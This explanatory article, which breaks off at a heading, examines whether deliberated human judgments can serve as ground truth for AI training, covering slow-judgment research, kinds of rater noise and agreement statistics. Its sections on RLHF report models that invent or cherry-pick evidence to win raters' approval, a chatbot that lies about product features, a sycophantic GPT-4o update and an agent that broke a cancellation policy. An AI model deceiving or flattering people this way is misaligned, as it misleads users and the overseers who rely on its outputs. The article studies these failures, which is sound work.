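# How reliable deliberated human judgments are as ground truth for training AI

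## What a deliberated judgment is and why AI would be trained to predict it

A deliberated judgment is the answer a person gives to a question after extended thought, research or discussion. Most of the human labels that developers use to train AI systems are reactions, given within seconds, to a piece of text or a pair of answers. Some researchers have proposed training AI to predict deliberated judgments instead. But people who think hard about a question still disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Whether their judgments can serve as ground truth (the answers against which developers train and score a model) depends on how much they vary and why.

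In May 2012, while running for US president, Mitt Romney told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had done more than slow the growth of the state's government: "we actually cut it." Someone with 30 seconds to judge this claim has little to go on beyond Romney's party and the general habits of politicians, and should put the probability that it is true near 50 percent. With six more minutes and a search engine, the same person may find the budget totals that Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, collected for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. State spending rose from $22.47 billion in the last fiscal year before Romney could affect it to $27.92 billion in the last year he could, so the person should now give the claim a much lower probability.

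The timings come from a real task in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018). Volunteers had 30 seconds to judge political statements of this sort, then a further 90 and a further 360 seconds to revise their answers, with a search tool on the screen. The Romney claim is the guiding example in Evans's 2017 workshop talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*. In it, an imaginary judge called Alice puts the claim at 50 percent after 20 seconds, 20 percent after 320, 25 percent after 540, and zero after days of research.

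### Fast and deliberated judgments

Evans and colleagues distinguish fast judgments from slow ones by time and access to outside information. A fast judgment takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. A slow, or deliberated, judgment may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and conversations with other people. The contrast resembles the psychologists' distinction between System 1 (quick, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (effortful, analytic thinking), but Evans and colleagues deliberately leave the mental process out of the definition. A person can do a little analysis inside 30 seconds, and the answer still counts as fast. This definition is sensible for data collection because a developer can record how long a rater (a person whose judgment becomes a label) had and which tools were open, but not which kind of thinking the rater used.

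In the talk's notation, h(x; t) is a person's judgment of item x after time t, and h\*(x) is the same person's judgment after long deliberation, say five days. No sharp threshold in t separates quick judgments from deliberated ones. Much of the evidence on human feedback comes from raters in between, who had three minutes for a reading question or ten for a computer program. Their judgments are slower than a click on a thumbs-up button but much faster than a fact-check, so results about them may not hold for five-day judgments. The time allowed is also only an upper limit, since a rater who finds the question easy or hopeless may stop 20 seconds into a six-minute period.

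### Why train on the slow verdict

People often change their minds for good reasons. A video lecture can seem useful at first glance but turn out to be full of errors once somebody traces its sources. A developer might accept fast labels if they were only a rough version of slow ones, but the problem gets worse when a system optimizes for them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. Developers collect human ratings of the chatbot's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until its outputs score highly on the reward model. This reinforces whatever raters approve of, whether or not it deserves approval. Evans raised this worry about signals that are easy to collect, such as quick ratings or advertising revenue. These signals correlate with slow judgments,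 so optimizing for them may work well for a while, but they will eventually diverge from those judgments.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a divergence of this kind. Their raters had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, raters approved the outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions (under two reward models) and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on reading, from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, under one of the reward models, and by 18.3 points on programming. The tuned models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the raters ran.

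The reward model behind that rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent was trained to predict the judgments of people who had no time limit. A reward model only approximates its labels, and optimization acts on that approximation, so giving labelers more time doesn't by itself guarantee against such a rise. The experiment also doesn't show how raters with more time would have judged the final outputs, because the people who judged them had only three minutes.

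*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what evaluators knew instead of how long they had. A chatbot advised simulated customers, played by another language model, who each wanted a product with a particular feature. The true score was −1 for a purchase that lacked the feature and 0 for no purchase, and a suitable purchase scored more the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and true score rose together. A study with human users had similar results. The definition of a slow judgment should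 include resources as well as time, because more time to think would not have told customers whether a product had the feature they wanted.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in a live product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

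Quick approval does not necessarily push a model in this direction, however. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases it when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the untuned model already produces. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also stresses that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data. Whether fast labels mislead therefore depends on the data set and has to be checked for each one.

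Deliberated judgments, however, take a long time to collect. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organization where Andreas Stuhlmüller worked on the problem, estimates that one slow judgment could take five hours. In that time, a person could make 600 judgments of 30 seconds each. A million slow labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. Ought therefore proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones with help from the fast ones. The 2018 data set was a first attempt at this.

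### Where the idea came from

Interest in predicting deliberated judgments grew out of the AI safety question of what a very capable system should aim at. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which takes whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Evans writes this considered approval of an action A as R\*(A) and has the agent choose the action with the highest R\*(A). This single rating is supposed to cover progress on the task, safety constraints and long-term effects.

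No overseer can spend five days on every action, so the agent must predict the rating, and the quality of the scheme depends on that prediction. Evans at Oxford and Stuhlmüller at Ought set out to study the prediction alone, using questions to classify instead of actions to choose. Ought also saw the work as a small-scale test of "distillation", in which a fast system learns to reproduce the judgments of people given more and more assistance. Evans and colleagues write that if this worked, a machine could make thousands of human-like slow judgments per second and still be interpretable to humans. They add that imitating human decisions is a promising route to safe AI only if the machine imitates the deliberate ones.

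### Three things a label can stand for

Suppose a training set labels Romney's sentence "False". The label might record a fact about Massachusetts or the verdict of a stated procedure, such as a fact-checking desk's. Or it might stand in for what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, with all the time, information and clear-headedness they could want. The label looks the same in each case, so it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

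By Jacobson's figures, spending rose about 24 percent between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2007, before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting for inflation, it fell by about 0.3 percent. As a share of income earned in the state, it rose by 0.13 percentage points. These facts are not in much doubt, but somebody has to decide which of them bears on the words "we actually cut it".

At PolitiFact, a writer researches the claim and recommends a ruling, and a panel of at least three editors decides. In this case PolitiFact used dollars unadjusted for inflation because Romney had not qualified his claim. PolitiFact also considers whether speakers deserve the credit they take, and Jacobson noted that a heavily Democratic legislature had rejected many of Romney's budget proposals. PolitiFact ruled the claim "False". Another fact-checking organization that required adjusting for inflation and had no rule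 about credit could have ruled the other way on the same figures without anyone making a mistake.

Ideal reflection might lead to yet another verdict. A voter who thinks of the size of government as what a state can buy could reflect for a month, settle on the inflation-adjusted series, and call the claim true but trivial. Another voter could reflect just as long and stay with unadjusted dollars. A developer can't look up either verdict. The verdict may also depend on when one asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for a course of events when they look back on it, and makes the definition relative to the date of looking back, because preferences change. It is also unclear whether reflection has a single endpoint.

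The PolitiFact labels in the 2018 task were of the procedural kind. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the "ground truth" there is an especially slow judgment by an expert. Evans gives two reasons for not aiming at the truth directly. The judgments of real interest depend partly on preferences, where there is no fact to predict, and some of the expert labels are wrong anyway. Data sets that look more objective also use deliberated judgments as ground truth. The "correct" answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

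What counts as an error in a label depends on which meaning the developer has in mind. If the label is a claim about Massachusetts, new budget records could show that it is wrong. If it records what PolitiFact ruled in 2012, it is wrong only if someone copied the ruling incorrectly. If it is a claim about what people would conclude after ideal reflection, the best available check is more and better deliberation. A model that predicts PolitiFact's rulings perfectly has learned how PolitiFact rules, including its preference for plain dollars and its rule about credit. Showing that the model has also learned the truth, or what thoughtful people would conclude, takes a separate argument.

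### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in recorded judgments that comes from real differences between items and would reappear on repetition. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. A simple model shows how far apart they can be. Write each recorded judgment of an item as t + b + e, where t is the right answer (in whichever of the three senses the developer intends), b is an error that recurs every time anyone judges that item, and e is an error that varies independently from one judgment to the next. Then

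reliability = Var(t + b) / (Var(t + b) + Var(e)).

The numerator includes the recurring error b, so a mistake that everyone makes every time counts as signal. If e is zero, reliability is 1 however large b is. Averaging over more raters shrinks e but does not change b.

In Massachusetts, for example, spending fell from $22.47 billion to $22.25 billion in the first budget year that Romney influenced. If raters check claims like Romney's by comparing a governor's first budget year with the year before, they will all call his claim true, and they will give the same answer next month. But they will be wrong about his governorship as a whole, during which spending rose by about a quarter, not adjusted for inflation.

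Something like this appears in the programming data of Wen and colleagues, where one rater's verdicts correlated 0.63 with another's but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing the raters had in common, the correlation between two of them would be the square of 0.49, or about 0.24. The observed figure is far higher, so they shared a good deal besides correctness, likely including their method. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program that fails only on complicated inputs would pass all of them. Judging the raters' accuracy only from their agreement would therefore overestimate it.

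### Raters, sessions and formats

Recorded judgments of the same item can differ because the raters differ. After 540 seconds, the imaginary Alice puts Romney's claim at 25 percent, while Bob, a second judge in the same talk, puts it at 70. Judgments can also differ between sessions, the separate occasions on which a rater judges. Alice might give another answer if she were asked the same question again next month. Finally, judgments can differ because of the deliberation format, which covers the time allowed, the information on hand, the instructions, whether people judge alone or in a group, the rule for reaching a verdict and the answer scale. If Alice and Bob were both told to use plain dollars, much of the gap between their answers might close.

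These sources of inconsistency are easily confounded. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate chatbot answers during everyday use and then rate 71 of the conversations again, on average 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. By the second rating, some participants had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The follow-up screen also showed participants the original exchange and a summary of what they had done since. With 71 pairs of ratings from eight people, there is too little data to separate the effect of a new session from the effect of new information.

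## Collecting judgments so that disagreement can be traced to its source

A developer has to plan comparisons between raters, sessions and formats before collecting any labels, because afterwards it is usually too late to find out which of them caused a disagreement. If nobody judged an item twice, there is no way to measure how consistent each rater is. If every rater had ten minutes and a search engine, nobody can tell what an hour would have changed. The 2018 data set, whose makers were unusually open about its faults, shows what happens without this planning.

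### What went wrong in 2018

Evans and colleagues collected about 26,500 judgments on two tasks, the PolitiFact task and Fermi Comparisons. In the second, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They could not look anything up. They had 15 seconds to enter a probability, and could then revise it up to the 75-second mark and again up to the 255-second mark.

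The total counts each person's answer to a question three times, once per time limit. The Fermi task has only about 6,200 slow judgments on 2,379 questions, or 2.6 per question, and the PolitiFact task has about 1.5 per statement. In both tasks the median participant answered five questions.

Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommend tasks that require people to do more research, and where a little more work gives a slightly better answer, because people won't put in effort that seems unlikely to help.

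They had also expected participants to have different strengths, such as science or sports, that an algorithm could learn. To check, they ranked participants on a random half of the answers and looked at how the same people did on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. But with so few answers per person, the test was unlikely to reveal differences among them. Someone who gets 70 percent of such questions right in the long run will get three or fewer out of five nearly half the time. One of the two best algorithms for predicting slow answers ignored the participant's identity and the content of the question. On PolitiFact, its mean squared error was 0.123, compared with 0.137 for guessing 50 percent every time.

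The data also can't show whether participants would have given the same answers on another day. Evans and colleagues describe no repeat sessions, and neither does the documentation that Ought published with the data. Their notation identifies each judgment only by question, user and stage (fast, medium or slow). The three stages can't substitute for repeat sessions, because in the later stages participants revise an answer they have just given, with more time.

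Recruitment may be part of the explanation. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the researchers found it hard to design a payment scheme that would get workers to try, rather than answer 50 percent to every question or look up the Fermi answers. They instead recruited volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probabilistic judgment, but volunteers can leave after five questions. Anyone who needs fifty judgments from each person, including some repeats, will probably have to pay participants and find another way to check effort.

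### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out a vocabulary for such inconsistencies. They use "noise" for unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. They imagine two judges in one courthouse who sentence the same ten defendants. Judge A may give longer sentences on average, which is level noise. The two may also rank the ten cases differently, because Judge A is more lenient about certain offenses and Judge B is harsher when the victim was vulnerable. This is pattern noise, which they think is often the largest kind. The same judge may also sentence the same defendant differently when she is tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise.

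Fact-checkers can differ in the same ways. If Bob gives politicians more benefit of the doubt than Alice does on every claim, that is level noise. If Alice adjusts budgets for inflation and Bob doesn't, they will differ on claims about spending but agree on claims about voting records, which is pattern noise. If Alice rates the same claim differently on another day because she happened to open a different search result, that is occasion noise. Calling all of this noise assumes it is unwanted, which is doubtful for the disagreement about inflation.

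Each kind of noise corresponds to a component of variance. Suppose a rater judges an item under some format, and write

judgment = overall average + item + rater + (item × rater) + (item × format) + remainder.

The item term is how far the item's average, over all raters and formats, lies from the overall average. The rater term is the rater's general severity or leniency, and its variance is the square of the level noise. The item × rater term is the rater's lasting reaction to this particular item, beyond their general severity or leniency, and corresponds to pattern noise. The remainder contains occasion noise and whatever else the equation leaves out. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the judgments. None of Kahneman's three kinds of noise corresponds to the item × format term, because they describe judges who all work under the same conditions. Format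 could also have its own term if all raters were harsher under one format, but that term would shift all items equally and wouldn't affect a ranking made within that format.

A published figure for pattern noise may or may not include occasion noise, because writers group the terms differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists occasion noise separately. Below, pattern noise means only the lasting part.

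### Writing down the format and the question

The first step is to describe every part of the format, from the time limit to the answer scale, in enough detail for somebody else to run it.

In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), experienced doctors read the case notes of patients who had died in hospital and judged whether better care could have prevented the death. They used a form to review set parts of the notes before giving an overall verdict. The British reviewers attended a full day and a half day of training, with practice reviews at home in between. The trainers tried to prevent disagreements caused by misreading the form or missing something in the notes, but did not try to remove differences of opinion. The format is worth copying because it makes the remaining disagreement much easier to interpret.

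The description should also list what raters cannot see. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) had a language model read conversations and judge whether automated customer-service agents had handled requests correctly. When the model judged an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with a scoring method that checked the final state of the database on only 56.2 percent of episodes. In one episode, the agent canceled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the model passed it. A person who had only the transcript could make the same mistake, even after thinking about it for an hour.

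The wording of the question matters too. The British doctors judged whether a death was preventable "on the balance of probability", while the American doctors judged whether it was preventable by better quality of care. The studies also took place about a decade apart, with different kinds of patients, so any difference between their results has several possible explanations. A developer who wants to compare two groups of raters should ask both the same question in the same words.

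The answer scale affects how much information each judgment provides. Participants in the 2018 study chose among 20 probabilities, but they answered many easy questions with 95 to 100 percent and many hard ones with 50 to 55, so most of the scale went unused. Evans and colleagues suggest numerical quantities, more categories or written reviews, but warn that richer answers are harder for a model to predict. A finer scale also doesn't necessarily make answers more reliable. The doctors rated each death both on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable and on a scale from 0 to 100. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 on both scales in Britain, and 0.23 and 0.22 in the United States.

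Asking for the answer in two forms caught some mistakes. In three British reviews, a doctor marked the death as definitely preventable but then put the chance of preventing it at 0, 4 or 5 percent. The researchers attributed the contradiction to confusion about the five-point scale, on which 1 meant "definitely yes". With only one scale, they might have mistaken these answers for sincere disagreements.

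Forcing raters to pick a single answer can also create inconsistency. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models each rater as having a stable set of acceptable answers and picking one of them when forced to choose. A rater who finds both "false" and "half true" defensible may choose one in March and the other in April. This would look like occasion noise, even though the rater's opinion never changed. If the form let raters mark every answer they would accept, this rater would mark both answers each time.

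### Having several raters judge the same items

Level and pattern noise can be detected only when different people judge the same items. The developer should assign the items, ideally at random. In the British hospital study, the researchers randomly assigned each of 191 sets of notes to at least two of 22 reviewers, for an average of 3.4 reviews per death.

The effects of thin overlap are easiest to see in a much bigger data set. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to 193,128 published papers on H1 Connect, a platform where biomedical researchers recommend work as good, very good or exceptional. In the simplest model, the experts' general severity accounted for 26 percent of the variance in ratings and the papers for 18 percent. When the model also allowed each expert to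 give different weight to features such as novelty or technical advance, severity and weighting together accounted for 61 percent, and papers and journals together for 7 percent. Shuffling the features at random reduced the share due to weighting from 49 percent to 0.6 percent, so the model's flexibility alone did not produce the original share.

This is a clever way to find pattern noise without repeat judgments, because it looks for tastes that show up across many papers. But the data have only about 1.2 ratings per paper, and the experts chose which papers to rate and attached the feature tags themselves. An expert who writes only about papers they love will look lenient, and one who uses the tag "new finding" only for papers that excite them will seem to prize novelty. When Ward and colleagues kept only papers with at least two ratings, from experts who had rated at least two papers,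 the shares for papers and weighting barely changed, while the share for general severity fell. The conclusion that judges matter more than papers therefore seems fairly safe on this platform, but the split between kinds of noise is less certain. Assigning papers at random and using a fixed description of each one would have removed most of the doubt.

### Repeating items in later sessions

Overlap alone can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise; the same person also has to judge the same thing more than once. In the British hospital data on the five-point scale, differences between deaths accounted for 27 percent of the variance, differences in reviewers' general severity for 14 percent and everything else for 58 percent. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out that nobody reviewed the same notes twice, so the 58 percent could come from doctors' lasting differences of opinion about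 particular cases, verdicts that would have changed on rereading, or any mixture of the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the general point that no statistical method can separate the interaction between rater and item from the random remainder when each rater scores each item only once.

Raters don't need to repeat every item, but the choice of which items to repeat matters. *Expert validation of prediction models for a clinical decision-support system in audiology* had an expert rate ten aspects of patients' hearing and later rate the first 15 patients again. The two sets of ratings agreed well on nearly every aspect, with a coefficient above 0.80. The exception was the first aspect on the form, probably because the expert was still learning the task. To avoid this problem, raters can begin with practice items, which Evans and colleagues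 also recommend, and the developer can draw the repeats from the middle of the first session.

The repeats should be spread over several sessions. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), an AI judge scored identical slide decks twice in each of two rounds of testing. In both rounds, most of the shift in scores came from a single session, as if the judge had scored everything in it slightly higher or lower. This evidence is weak, because a test that treated sessions as the unit of analysis found nothing significant (p = 0.375) and the judge was a language model. But the precaution seems sensible for people too, since they have good and bad days. If a rater does all the repeats in one afternoon, the effect of their mood can be mistaken for a lasting change of mind.

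The information available to raters should also stay the same between sessions. In the chatbot study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, raters had tried or checked some of the advice before they rated it again. In a fact-checking task, the developer can save the web pages available in the first session and offer them again in the second. Raters may remember their earlier verdict, especially if they spent hours on it, so the description of the format should state how much time passed between sessions.

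### Running some items under a second format

If everyone judges under one format, the item × format term cannot be separated from the effect of the item itself. Raters who all judge Romney's claim in plain dollars, as PolitiFact did, may agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would not reveal that the verdict depends on using plain dollars. The developer can detect this dependence by having some items judged under a second format. The second format should differ in a way that is not supposed to matter for the intended use, because that is where a difference in verdicts would do damage.

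Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) did this with quick judgments in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. They used a benchmark that presents the same commonsense questions both as multiple-choice questions and as true-or-false items. Researchers can use the same design for deliberated judgments, replacing the two question types with longer and shorter time limits or with private and group verdicts.

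Half the raters should start with each format, because if everyone judges alone in May and in a group in June, any difference in their judgments could come from either the format or the session. The two formats also need separate sessions. The hospital reviewers filled in both scales in the same sitting, and their five-point answers accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the British 0-to-100 scores, after adjustment for differences between reviewers. This shows that the doctors translated their opinions from one scale to the other fairly consistently, but not how well a review on one scale would match a fresh review on the other, which a developer would need to know before merging two data sets.

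### Keeping every individual label

Each record should contain the rater, the item, the session, the format, the position of the item in the session, the time actually spent and the answer. Time spent is easy to forget. Evans and colleagues found that existing collections of slow judgments did not record it, so nobody knows, for example, whether the reviewer of an academic paper took ten minutes or two hours.

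Developers often combine individual labels into a majority vote or an average and discard the originals, which nobody can then recover from the combined result. When Kejriwal and colleagues wanted to audit commonsense benchmarks, they had to collect new labels because most of the benchmarks did not come with separate labels from several people. Some publications were vague about whether more than one person had labeled each item.

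The same problem is worse in group deliberation. Hesselberg and colleagues note that a panel's single agreed score hides how far apart its members were. Agreement can also rise after a discussion because people defer to a confident colleague, without the verdict getting any better. The remedy is to record everyone's private judgment before and after the discussion. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* did this with seven experts, who estimated disease risks for the release of the sihek, a kingfisher, discussed their estimates and then estimated again. The experts' estimates moved further apart on nine of the 20 quantities, moved closer together on seven and stayed equally spread on four. A record of only the group's final averages would have hidden this, and a reader might have assumed that the discussion had brought the experts together.

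### Measuring agreement

The simplest summary of such data is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two independent judgments are the same. This rate depends heavily on how often raters use each answer. If nearly all claims in a set are true, two raters who almost always answer "true" without reading the claims will agree on nearly all of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement rate, p_o, with the rate p_e that would result if each rater gave answers at random in their usual proportions:

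κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table below shows two invented sets of 100 claims, each judged by two raters. In both sets, the raters disagree on ten claims, and each rater judges five of those ten to be true.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer "true" | 45 | 88 |
| Both raters answer "false" | 45 | 2 |
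| The raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

In the lopsided set, each rater answers "true" for 93 claims, so chance would produce 0.93² + 0.07², or 87 percent agreement. The raters exceed this by only three of a possible thirteen points.

The raters of the lopsided set may have been just as good as the raters of the balanced set. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on 5 percent of claims would produce roughly the balanced column if half the claims were true, and roughly the lopsided column if 98 percent were. The low kappa in the lopsided set is still a warning, because each rater marked seven claims as false and they had only two of these in common. That should worry a developer who cares about catching false claims, but it may not matter to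 one who only needs most labels to be right. Reporting kappa together with the agreement rate and the answer frequencies lets readers decide whether a low kappa matters for their purpose.

Plain kappa handles two raters and treats all disagreements alike, so a gap between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale counts as much as a gap between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by its distance. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It is

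α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement observed between ratings of the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, with any suitable measure of distance between answers. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for messy data because it accepts any number of raters and still works when some ratings are missing. That suits slow judgments, since few developers can pay every rater to deliberate on every item.

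The usual statistic for numerical answers is the intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. Only some versions include differences in raters' general severity in that total.

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on the items as well as the raters. Hesselberg and colleagues compared grant reviews at four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from the application's mean, the smallest gap of the four, yet the intraclass correlation for a single review was also the lowest, at 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the average gap was 1.00 and the correlation was 0.26. The Foundation Dam's correlation was lowest because its scores covered the narrowest range, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between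 applications. A developer can raise the correlation by adding obviously good or bad items, without any rater becoming more careful. The items in a reliability study should therefore resemble the ones on which the model will be used.

### From the components to a reliability figure

An invented example shows how the design is useful. Suppose raters score a set of arguments and the scores have a total variance of 100, of which 50 comes from items, 5 from rater level, 15 from item × rater, 10 from item × format, and 20 from occasion and remainder.

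The developer can work out these components by comparing pairs of judgments. When a single rater scores many arguments, that rater's leniency raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it adds nothing to the variance among them. Removing the 5 for leniency leaves a variance of 95. The correlation between two sets of scores for the same arguments is then the variance they share divided by 95.

| Two sets of scores from | Shared variance | Correlation |
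|---|---|---|
| One rater, one format, two sessions | 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 | 0.79 |
| One rater, two formats, two sessions | 50 + 15 = 65 | 0.68 |
| Two raters, one format | 50 + 10 = 60 | 0.63 |
| Two raters, two formats | 50 | 0.53 |

The remaining components can be found by subtraction. Within one format, a rater shares 75 units with their own later scores and 60 with another rater's, so lasting differences of opinion account for 15. Two raters share 60 units within a format and 50 across formats, so the format accounts for 10. The 20 units that a rater's own repeat scores don't share are occasion noise and remainder. Without repeat judgments, the rows for one rater would be missing, and the developer would know only that pattern and occasion noise came to 35 units together. The hospital researchers couldn't separate the two either. Real estimates are also less precise than these. With 191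 deaths and more than 600 reviews, the 95 percent interval for the share due to differences between deaths ran from 0.19 to 0.39.

Measuring pattern noise requires this kind of comparison, which not all published formulas include. Kejriwal and colleagues first define pattern noise as the spread of the items' average labels. They point out that this gives 0.49 for a benchmark in which 60 percent of the sentences are plausible and all raters agree about every sentence. Their replacement measures how much the spread of labels varies from one item to the next. It is zero if the raters agree about everything, but also if they split evenly on every item.

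The reliability of a single judgment depends on what the developer wants it to represent. Suppose the developer wants to rank arguments that the same rater has scored. If the verdicts only need to reflect what people conclude under this format, the item × format term counts as signal, and reliability is 60/95, or 0.63. If the verdicts should hold however people deliberate, that term counts as error, and reliability is 50/95, or 0.53. If different raters score different arguments, differences in their leniency also count as error, and the figures fall to 60/100 and 50/100.

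Averaging over more raters shrinks pattern and occasion noise toward zero but leaves the item × format term unchanged. With unlimited raters in one format, the averages would have a variance of 60, of which 50 would carry over to other formats, so the reliability across formats would rise only to 50/60, or 0.83. Splitting the raters between two formats would halve the item × format term and raise the limit to 50/55, or 0.91. How many raters are worth paying for depends on the training method, but the components show when a second format is a better use of the money. They also determine the noise ceiling, which is the best score a perfect model could get against such labels.

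The target could also be one person's considered verdict, as in the 2018 study, where the algorithms had to predict a particular participant's answers. The item × rater term then becomes part of the signal, and reliability within one format is 75/95, or 0.79. A model of Alice has to learn her habit of adjusting for inflation, even though that habit would be an error in an estimate of what people in general would conclude.

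## How far careful raters agree with one another

Two careful people who judge the same items usually disagree on between a fifth and a third of them. How serious this is depends on which items the researchers chose and how common each verdict is, so labels with 80 percent agreement can be useful or nearly useless.

### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. Its reviewers read whole papers, see the authors' replies and discuss each case before a decision, so these are deliberated judgments. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as the conference's program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random,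 but assigned the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Both committees finished reviewing 166 of the papers.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. Cortes had predicted 25 percent and Lawrence 20. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, so by chance they would have agreed on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735, or 61.3 percent. They actually agreed on 74.1 percent, which gives

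κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33.

Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so a rerun with different reviewers would have replaced about half the program. Many people at the conference were more struck by this figure than by the 26 percent disagreement rate, from which it follows. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and they disagree on a share d, then about half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The share of accepted papers that would change is d / (2a), or 0.259 / (2 × 0.262) = 0.49. If the committees had decided at random, 74 percent of the accepted papers would have changed. The estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would survive a rerun between 38 and 64 percent.

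The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment when the conference was more than five times as large, duplicating a random tenth of the submissions without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent expected from random decisions. That gives a kappa of 0.34, and 50.6 percent of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn after their first reviews, which count as agreements. Excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6 percent, although both committees would probably have rejected most of them.

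Many of the splits were close calls. The chairs who had handled the split papers could read the other committee's reviews afterwards, and the organizers received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. Chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement in 48 percent of the responses, stood by their original decision in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in 7 percent. During the review, area chairs had also marked decisions they would not mind moving up or down a step. If those near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23 to 16 percent.

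But some disagreements were not close calls, since on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Even people who know the work well can disagree about it. In a separate survey, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

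Reviewer agreement looks similar at more recent conferences. In *PRAIB* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha among human reviewers varies by conference and year, but every value falls in the range conventionally labeled "slight to fair".

### Medical experts as adjudicators

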